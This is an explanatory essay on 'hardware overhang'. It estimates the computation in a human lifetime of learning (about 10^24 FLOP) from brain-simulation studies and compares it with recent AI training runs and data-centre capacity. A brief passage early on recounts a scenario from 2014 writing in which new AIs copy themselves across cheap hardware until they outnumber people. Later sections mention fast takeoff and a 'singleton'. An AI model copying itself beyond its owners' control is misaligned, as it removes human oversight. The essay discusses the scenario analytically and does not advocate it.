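# Hardware overhang if human-level learning from experience needs only a lifetime's worth of computation

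## What does it mean to say that the algorithm is missing and the hardware is not?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hardware overhang is a state in which far more computing hardware exists than an undiscovered algorithm would need. The idea mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work a human can, including learning new work unaided. Nobody has an algorithm that learns from experience as efficiently as a human brain does. Yet common estimates suggest that a brain performs only about 10^24 arithmetic operations between birth and adulthood, and AI companies already use several hundred times as many in their largest training runs. If those estimates are right, and if a machine could learn as efficiently as a brain, then AGI still requires the discovery of an algorithm but not more hardware, because the computers that would run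 it are already in data centres.

### Counting computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures a rate, the number of operations performed each second. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II. The training took about 10^23 FLOP over 14 days, according to Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). That works out at roughly 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Hardware a tenth as fast could have done the same training in 140 days. Estimates in this field often differ by several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

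Training produces a system, and running puts it to use. A company that makes a speech-transcription program may spend weeks training it on a hall full of processors, adjusting the program's internal numbers after each batch of recordings, and a phone can then run the result. Training compute is the total FLOP spent to produce the trained system. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate one copy at human speed. In a brain the two activities coincide, since a person learns while going about their life, and so the estimate for a brain is a simple product:

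lifetime compute = brain's FLOP/s × seconds from birth to adulthood ≈ 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

10^9 seconds is about 30 years. Byrnes takes the calculation from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose "lifetime anchor" hypothesis is that the compute needed to train a transformative AI is tied to this number.

What a system learns from also matters. Suppose a programmer collects a million recorded chess games between strong players and adjusts a program whenever it fails to predict the next move. The program learns by imitation, so its skill comes from those players. If the programmer instead supplies only the rules, lets the program play against itself and adjusts it according to which side won, it learns from experience, meaning from the results of its own actions and observations. Developers of large language models use both methods. They first train a model to imitate a vast body of human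 text, then have it attempt tasks such as mathematics problems and adjust it according to the results. So machines that learn from experience already exist. The missing algorithm is a brain-like one, which would learn from experience across the whole range of things a person can learn, using roughly as little data and computation as the brain does.

### One term, several surpluses

Writers on the future of AI first used the term for hardware that would *run* AI systems. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a late software breakthrough would make the transition to advanced AI more abrupt, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in their survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general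 intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody found them, cheap hardware would be plentiful. The new AIs could copy themselves, or be copied by their owners, across all of it until they outnumbered people, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a human.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, made the overhang part of a larger theory of how quickly a human-level machine might become a vastly superhuman one. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises his point that buying more hardware is among the easiest ways to improve a working system, and that a project could grow by orders of magnitude through purchases alone. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, later defined the term generally as any situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists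 by the time the software does. It also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare.

The argument from a human lifetime is primarily about training. Byrnes speaks of a massive hardware overhang because he thinks that training a brain-like system from scratch could plausibly cost less than $10 million. A system can be very expensive to train and still cheap to run, but a brain-like algorithm that was cheap to train would also be cheap to run. Byrnes estimates that hardware like AlphaStar's, some 400 chips, could get through 30 years of subjective experience in 140 days, which is about 80 times real time. By the same arithmetic, those chips could run about 80 copies at human speed after training.

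The term "hardware overhang" is also used for two other surpluses, neither of which requires a missing algorithm. The first appears when training a model takes much more computing power than running a copy of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the end of training would then free the hardware to run large numbers of fast-thinking copies. This would happen even with an algorithm that everyone has known for years. The second surplus is the hardware that would accumulate if developers paused work on AI while chip factories kept producing, which some people have offered as a reason never to pause.

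"Compute overhang" has several meanings, so people often misunderstand each other. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman reports that he had seen researchers use several definitions, and that the friends he asked gave him still others. He prefers to define an overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but thinks people would do better to avoid the term or define it each time. A plurality of his friends took it to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considers that concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the answer depends on how good the methods are assumed to be. He adds that forecasters should care about the hardware a laboratory could use, not the world's total stock.

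The complaint comes close to the sense at issue in the lifetime argument, but I do not think it defeats that argument. A commenter under the post answers that the question of whether a few findable insights would let somebody build AGI on far less compute than the largest current training runs is intelligible and strategically important. The brain makes that question more definite. At least one physical system is known to be that economical, so the claim that we have enough hardware for an algorithm as economical as the brain can be true or false. But the brain gives no indication of how easy the insights are to find, so a forecaster could know the exact size of the overhang and still not know when AGI would be built. The commenter grants that even with complete knowledge of every possible design, one would still be unsure how long researchers would take to find the right one.

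### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the argument is short.

1. The computation in a human lifetime of learning is modest by the standards of present-day computing.
2. A machine could learn from experience as cheaply as a brain does.
3. Existing clusters, meaning groups of processors that work together as one machine, far exceed what a lifetime of learning would require.
4. So once somebody knows the algorithm, a shortage of hardware would not delay AGI.

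Premises 1 and 3 are matters of estimation. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, and Byrnes is unusually open about the assumptions he needs to reach it. He supposes that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a learning algorithm, and that this algorithm differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, the layered models behind today's AI. He also supposes that people could understand the algorithm, although nobody yet does, and that somebody eventually will. He says he does not exactly believe these assumptions, and he offers no evidence for them in the essay, because he wants to explore what would follow if they were true.

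Byrnes argues that rich companies have not trained AGI because people cannot use an algorithm that does not yet exist. If his assumptions hold, this answers the objection that companies could have trained AGI years ago if it needed so little computation. Past failures are evidence against the algorithms people have tried, but only weak evidence about an untried one, and they do not support it either.

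The third premise compares an amount of computation, a lifetime of learning, with the speed of a cluster. "Exceeds" therefore has to mean that the cluster could do that much computation within a tolerable time. That depends on whether the work can be divided among many processors. A child learns one day after another, and Byrnes's figure of 140 days holds only if a brain-like algorithm can run in parallel at least as well as AlphaStar's training did. A FLOP count also leaves out memory and the traffic between chips. Byrnes thinks neither would change the conclusion, but warns that he is no expert on parallel computing.

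This conclusion rules out hardware as a source of delay, but not other sources. Engineers would still have to turn a researcher's rough code into something fast and reliable at scale, and Byrnes's median guess for that work is three to six years. He considers it plausible (a probability above 25%) that industrial training of transformative systems would follow an understanding of the algorithm in less than ten years.

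### What people add to it

Discussions of hardware overhang usually go beyond step 4. Byrnes opens *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by recalling a scenario that he says was common a decade or two earlier, in which a small team uses very little compute to take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. This scenario combines a sudden arrival with a fast takeoff. Because the team needs so little hardware, it also suggests that many actors could do the same. None of these claims follows from the four steps alone.

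Sudden arrival requires that the algorithm do little until nearly all of it is in place, and that the engineering go quickly. If researchers instead found the algorithm piecemeal, and each partial version worked somewhat better than the last, companies would put idle or redirectable hardware behind the first version that earned money, and ability would climb over years. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* asks why a project would reach human level without already having used a great deal of hardware, if hardware is cheap and useful. Another participant suggests that the right algorithm may not work at all until it is complete, but concedes that the jump would then need its own explanation, which the overhang cannot provide. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rather rare in technologies with extreme profit potential.

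Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is fast if it takes months or less. Bostrom's scheme for thinking about its speed is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Surplus hardware could raise the effort, for instance by running thousands of AI researchers instead of one. It could also make some improvements easy, since adding machines takes little ingenuity. But an estimate of the computation in a human childhood does not show how hard the *next* improvements in the algorithm would be. One of the ten steps in Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff, as the reading-group notes set it out, is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the point where the system drives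 most of its own progress and superintelligence. The notes' author does not think the argument holds. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Either way, the evidence has to come from the record of research and its returns, not from the brain. The notes also attribute to the writer Kevin Kelly the objection that even a large population of fast digital researchers might spend much of its time waiting for slower processes.

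Whether many actors could train a human-level learner depends on who has the algorithm. If training took little compute, a university or a mid-sized company could afford the run, but it would still need the method, people to implement it, and suitable data or environments for the system to learn in. Many groups might be able to do it if the discoverers published the method or several others were close behind, but only the discoverers could if they kept it secret and nobody else was near it.

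This claim is also hard to reconcile with a fast takeoff. *Superintelligence 27* (2015) summarises Bostrom's view that a larger hardware overhang gives small projects a better chance and also speeds up the intelligence explosion. A faster explosion raises the chance of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Both effects could be real, since a small project might be the one that wins. But for many actors to end up with such systems, the algorithm would have to spread faster than its first owner could turn it into a decisive lead.

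## How much computation does a human lifetime of learning take?

Nearly all the doubt about the 10^24 FLOP figure concerns the brain's rate of computation, because no instrument can measure it. The lifetime argument relies on an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

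### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's own signalling. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down, and the size of the push depends on the strength, or weight, of that synapse. A neuron whose voltage passes a threshold fires a spike of its own. The cost of imitating the synapses is a product of three numbers:

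FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

lowest inputs: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

highest inputs: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, and a textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron implies a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The synapse count is less certain than the neuron count, because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, considers 10^14 a much better guess than 10^15. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex.

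Recordings from living brains usually show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These recordings probably overestimate the average, since they tend to pick up active cells and miss silent ones. Several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of about 100 spikes a second, a rate that some neurons can exceed. Carlsmith relies mainly on the energy that spikes use. He cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16, and it rose only to 0.94 when he chose assumptions that all lowered the estimated energy per spike. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1. Firing rate is the best constrained of the three inputs, because the brain's energy supply limits how high it can be.

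The number of FLOP needed per spike is much more a matter of judgement. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition and therefore one FLOP. That addition may need less precision than a standard FLOP, which works on 32-bit numbers, because most published estimates of the information in a synapse's strength run from a fraction of a bit to about five bits. Real synapses are more complicated than this model, because they release their chemicals only some of the time and their effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over milliseconds. Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 that the rise and fall alone takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for what neuroscientists have not yet found.

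The product leaves out the work of determining whether each neuron fires. Neurons are thousands of times fewer than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand or more times a second whether or not a spike arrives, and then the two costs come out similar. The cost of an update depends on how faithful the model of the neuron has to be. Carlsmith scales several published models up to 10^11 neurons:

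| Model of one neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the cell's electrical currents | 120 | 10,000 | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer artificial network that imitates one cortical cell | 10^7 | 1,000 | 10^21 |

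The last row comes from work by Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The networks needed seven layers when the simulation included a particular type of receptor, but only one hidden layer without it. If every neuron in the brain required the larger network, the brain estimate would be 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times higher than 10^15. Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were trying to reproduce voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's work may not require. He also argues that the computation needed to predict a system doesn't measure how much the system can compute. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, even though nobody could use a hurricane as one. His range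 for firing decisions is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

To account for learning, the model must also change with experience. Synapses strengthen and weaken, neurons become more or less ready to fire, and connections grow and disappear. Many of these changes are slow or rare. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Even a large computation for each such event would add little to an estimate that already covers 10^14 spikes through synapses every second. Changes that last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds might add more, and biologists understand little about how synapses work at the molecular level. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers both signalling and learning, and that the brain's other mechanisms, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue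 and signals from non-neuronal cells, would not add a comparable amount.

Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He presents these as personal degrees of confidence and stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains, participants favoured levels of detail that would take a higher figure, between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though people who choose to attend such a workshop are unlikely to be a neutral sample either.

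Attempts to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans* suggest that researchers know little about which details matter. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions, and a shortage of computing power did not seem to be the main reason.

### Other routes to the same number

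The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, measures how much computation the machine needs, and scales up to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the work of the retina takes 10^9 calculations a second, which scales to 10^14 for the brain. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued from networks for image recognition, speech and translation that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

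These comparisons are uncertain because the retina may not be typical of the brain, and we don't know enough about what the visual cortex does to be sure that an image classifier does the same job. Some recent network models of retinal cells also need far more computation than Moravec's figure implies. Carlsmith treats the comparisons with visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

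Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 would allow at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. The true figure is probably far lower, because the brain uses energy for much besides computation. Byrnes gives the example of a nerve fibre that burns energy along its whole length merely to move a signal. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, but he thinks the computation needed to match the brain's abilities is unlikely to exceed this limit. If he is right, it cannot be anywhere near the 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s that the neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated for a molecular simulation of the brain.

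The communication method estimates the brain's computation from the traffic between neurons. AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second and applied the ratio of communication to arithmetic found in a handful of computers. This gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which overlaps the upper part of the mechanistic range and slightly exceeds it. Carlsmith had not vetted this estimate. It is also less independent than it looks, because the traffic figure is AI Impacts' own synapse count multiplied by its own estimate of the firing rate. The method adds the assumption that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, and there is little reason to expect that they do.

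### From a second to a lifetime

Multiplying by 10^9 seconds carries the range over unchanged:

low: 10^13 × 10^9 = 10^22 FLOP

central: 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

high: 10^17 × 10^9 = 10^26 FLOP

The low end of the synapse estimate combines the lowest value of every input and the high end combines the highest. Each combination is less likely than any one of its values, so the range is not a statistical confidence interval. The true figure could also fall outside it. Carlsmith gives a chance of up to 10% that a brain's abilities require more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which implies the same chance that a lifetime takes more than 10^30 FLOP. Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, which would make a lifetime 10^23 FLOP or less. The choice of 30 years matters much less, since counting only the first 16 would roughly halve the total.

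Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used the product in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which sets out six hypotheses about the compute needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Under one hypothesis, the lifetime anchor, human-designed learning methods are about as efficient as human learning, so training takes roughly as much computation as a child's brain performs before adulthood. She then multiplied by about a thousand to allow for less efficient machines. That gave a median of 10^27 FLOP, or 10^28 after she gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already have afforded. A 2022 summary of her work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives only these larger figures for the anchor, so a reader could easily mistake them for estimates of the brain's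 own computation.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Besides the argument from what companies could have afforded, her main reason was that the AI systems of the time needed many more examples than a person does to learn a comparable skill. But she was estimating only how much compute researchers would need with the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work. Someone who expects a fundamentally different algorithm to be found later could accept her 5% and still think that algorithm would need 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes acknowledges in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected the assumptions he was exploring.

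Her evolution anchor is instead the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, at about 10^25 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP. That is 17 orders of magnitude more than the computation in a lifetime, and it would be the relevant figure if developers first had to repeat evolution's search for a good learner.

### Memory

A learner also needs memory to store what it learns. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the computer has all the memory it can use and can access it fast enough. In practice, memory may run out before computing power does. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

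Byrnes estimates that the information stored in a person's cortex would compress to about 10^11 bits, or some 10 gigabytes, which is one bit for every thousand synapses. Counting 10^14 synapses at one to five bits each gives roughly 12 to 60 terabytes, but he thinks this greatly overstates what a person knows. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information that large language models store, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about celebrities and insects. From the size of such models, he reckons that this share would compress to about 10^10 bits, and he scales that up to the whole cortex. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same total.

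Byrnes argues that a brain might need a thousand synapses for each bit because a synapse calculates as well as stores. If a piece of knowledge is used in a thousand different calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it, whereas a computer can keep one copy and fetch it each time. The visual cortex is a fairly clear example. Its many small patches each receive input from a tiny part of the scene, and each patch seems to have to learn separately how to detect an edge. Byrnes admits he has no equally tidy explanation for most of the rest of the cortex.

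In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A commenter had reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much English text might compress to only about 3 gigabytes, but Peek could also memorise phone books, which compress less well, so Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes.

The other correction matters more for training. He had confused the amount of information a brain usefully stores with the capacity it needs to learn. He now suspects that a learner keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case one gains support, and that it could discard nearly all of them once it finished learning. If so, a machine might need far more memory during training than afterward, and neither 10 nor 100 gigabytes would be a good estimate of the memory needed for training.

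Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, estimates a much larger requirement. According to Byrnes, Cannell holds that training an AGI would take about a thousand graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) because of the memory needed, not the arithmetic. A thousand GPUs with 100 gigabytes each would hold 100 terabytes, or one byte per synapse, which fits the view that a machine must store something for each connection. Cannell also stresses the limits on moving data. GPUs of 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory. A synapse avoids this transfer because it stores its weight where it uses it.

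Byrnes replies that 10^12 bytes a second is plenty. At that speed, a single gaming GPU could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. With his corrected limit of 100 gigabytes, it could read through everything ten times a second, but the contents would no longer fit on the 16-gigabyte card he had assumed. He doubts that thinking requires so much reading anyway. People often fail to recall something until someone reminds them, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

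Cannell's deeper objection, in Byrnes's paraphrase, is that compact storage requires more computation, so fitting the brain's memory into a few gigabytes would increase the FLOP needed. Byrnes tests this against GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process one piece of text and learn from it. A tenth of the cortex, at his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole, would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. The model with the compact memory therefore uses a tenth as much computation, the opposite of what the objection implies. The comparison is loose, since it equates one pass through a language model with one human thought, and Byrnes lowered his confidence a little after hearing Cannell's criticism. The estimates of memory range from 10 gigabytes to 100 terabytes, a span of four orders of magnitude,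 which is as wide as the range for computation.

### What a FLOP can mean in a brain

Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so the statement that a brain performs 10^24 FLOP by adulthood is shorthand. It means that a computer with the right program could probably do what a brain does over those years with about that much arithmetic. Carlsmith compares making such estimates to working out whether a builder has enough bricks for a bridge when he knows of only one bridge across the river. If that bridge is made of brick, he can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, he can work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, he learns that a certain number is enough, but not whether fewer would do.

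The number of FLOP/s needed to match a brain depends on how much of the brain's detail the computer has to reproduce. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation would need between 10^15 FLOP/s, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, and 10^43, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. In December 2025, Byrnes illustrated this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to emulate it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's clock speed. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well enough, with occasional flaws and patches for particular titles.

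The lifetime argument only requires a machine to match the brain's abilities, so the kind of imitation that takes less computation would be enough. The true requirement could therefore be well below 10^24, though it is unclear how far below. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, a machine that had to match people at everything could not save much computation.

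Carlsmith also distinguishes the FLOP/s that would be enough for a task from the FLOP/s of a system that engineers could find, and he estimates only the first. The lifetime figure therefore assumes a program that starts with whatever evolution gives a newborn's brain, including its way of learning. It includes the computation needed to run that program from infancy to adulthood, but not the computation that researchers would use on failed attempts to write it.

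## How far do existing clusters exceed a lifetime of computation?

The largest AI training run with a public estimate used about 500 times as much computation as the central figure for a human lifetime. That run produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for a lifetime.

### When training runs passed 10^24 FLOP

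A standard rule of thumb for language models allows six FLOP of training for every parameter and every token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM, a language model announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24. On these figures, developers passed the central estimate for a lifetime between mid-2020 and the spring of 2022. Cotra supplies the estimate for AlphaStar, and Epoch AI those for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3:

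| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

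When training runs first passed a lifetime of computation depends on which estimate of the brain is right. If a lifetime takes only 10^22 FLOP, DeepMind had passed it by 2017, when its Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero became the first models trained on more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. AlphaGo Zero learned from experience, by playing against itself, but it learned only Go. If a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, the first model known to have passed it is Grok 3, according to Epoch AI.

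Companies seldom publish their training compute, so most of these numbers are estimated from hardware, training time or test scores. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. If the estimate for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, its training compute would still be 17 times the central lifetime figure. Estimates of the brain's computation are much more uncertain than these training estimates.

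In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs may have been kept secret, but companies have also had reasons to use their hardware for something other than a larger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find better training methods, and that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether any developer would train a model on 10^27 FLOP, a thousand lifetimes, before June 2027.

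### From operations to hours

The H100, a chip made by Nvidia, is the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. It can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic calculation might count 40% of that speed:

one H100: 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s

time on one H100: 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 79 years

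time on 200,000 H100s: 2.5 × 10^9 ÷ 200,000 = 12,500 seconds ≈ 3.5 hours

So two or three H100s would match the computing speed of one brain, and a large cluster could do a lifetime's computation in an afternoon. xAI's Colossus 1 was the largest cluster in the world in February 2025, when it reached 200,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis site of that name had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, and by November Epoch AI (2026) put the largest known data centre at 1.5 million.

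The cost of the hardware sets a minimum price for a run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 for each H100-equivalent. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about 90 cents an hour. A customer who rents chips also pays for electricity, staff, idle time and the owner's profit. The costs below assume an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, and the times assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips.

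| FLOP needed | Where the figure comes from | 200,000 H100s | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Cost at $3 per chip-hour | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Lifetime, low end | 2 minutes | 17 seconds | $21,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^24 | Lifetime, central | 3.5 hours | 28 minutes | $2.1 million | 500 |
| 10^26 | Lifetime, high end | 15 days | 46 hours | $210 million | 5 |
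| 10^27 | Central × 1,000 | 145 days | 19 days | $2.1 billion | 0.5 |
| 10^28 | Cotra's adjusted median | 4 years | 6 months | $21 billion | 0.05 |
| 10^30 | Carlsmith's high tail | 400 years | 53 years | $2.1 trillion | 0.0005 |

At 10^24 FLOP, the overhang is very large. Thousands of organisations could afford the $2 million for a run, though far fewer own a cluster of this size. At 10^26, a well-funded company could still do the run several times a year. The overhang nearly disappears at 10^27, which is twice the largest known run and would occupy the largest data centre for almost three weeks. At 10^30 there is no overhang, since even all of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold through 2025 would need about four years to finish the run.

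The calculation therefore depends less on the exact number of chips than on the inefficiency factor, which is how many times more compute a machine would need than a human uses in a lifetime. With a factor of 1,000, a run that would have taken an afternoon becomes the largest training run in history. Hardware growth can make up for some inefficiency. If the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it grows tenfold in about two years, so each extra factor of ten in the requirement would add roughly two years to the wait. That growth rate is uncertain, since Epoch AI fitted it to only ten record-holding data centres.

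The conversion can be checked against *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), which estimated how many such runs the largest site could complete each month. By Epoch AI's later count, that site then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, they would finish 18 or 19 runs a month, close to Lee's figure of more than 20. But a data centre is not necessarily one training cluster. Three companies share Colossus 2, for example, and any of them would have to displace other work to use the whole site.

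### Dividing one life among many chips

To finish a lifetime of learning in 3.5 hours, a machine would have to learn 80,000 times faster than a person. That is hard if it has to learn things in order, as a child does. A signal between distant parts of a brain takes roughly ten milliseconds. At 80,000 times normal speed, the machine would have to deliver the same signal in about 125 nanoseconds, and light travels less than 40 metres in that time. Network links between servers usually take longer than that, even without counting the time for computation.

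A cluster could still use all its chips if many copies of the learner had different experiences at the same time and pooled what they learned. Current training similarly processes many pieces of text at once and combines the resulting adjustments to the model. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm could do the same. If it could not, training a single learner would take longer than the calculated hours, which reflect only how much arithmetic the cluster can do.

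How much longer depends partly on the traffic between chips. AI Impacts compared brains with supercomputers by how many messages they can pass around a network each second, and on that measure the best supercomputers of 2015 fell slightly short of running a brain in real time. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that this comparison is too pessimistic because most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain tissue 13.5 millimetres on a side, most messages would stay within a chip, and he calculates that the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the total AI Impacts used. The calculation is rough, and a second way of counting nerve fibres gave him a much higher number. With 200,000 chips, each cube would be less than 2 millimetres on a side, so a larger share of the messages would have to cross between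 chips.

These limits are a serious objection to finishing in an afternoon, but a much weaker one to finishing within a year. At the pace of Byrnes's 140-day run, about 80 times real time, the same ten-millisecond signal would have 125 microseconds to arrive, which an ordinary data-centre network can manage. Developers do have a reason to avoid very long runs, which Epoch AI has modelled. Chips, algorithms and budgets improve in the meantime, so a rival that starts later may finish with a better system. The learner could also be slowed further if it needs to practise in the physical world.

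### If it was affordable, why had nobody done it?

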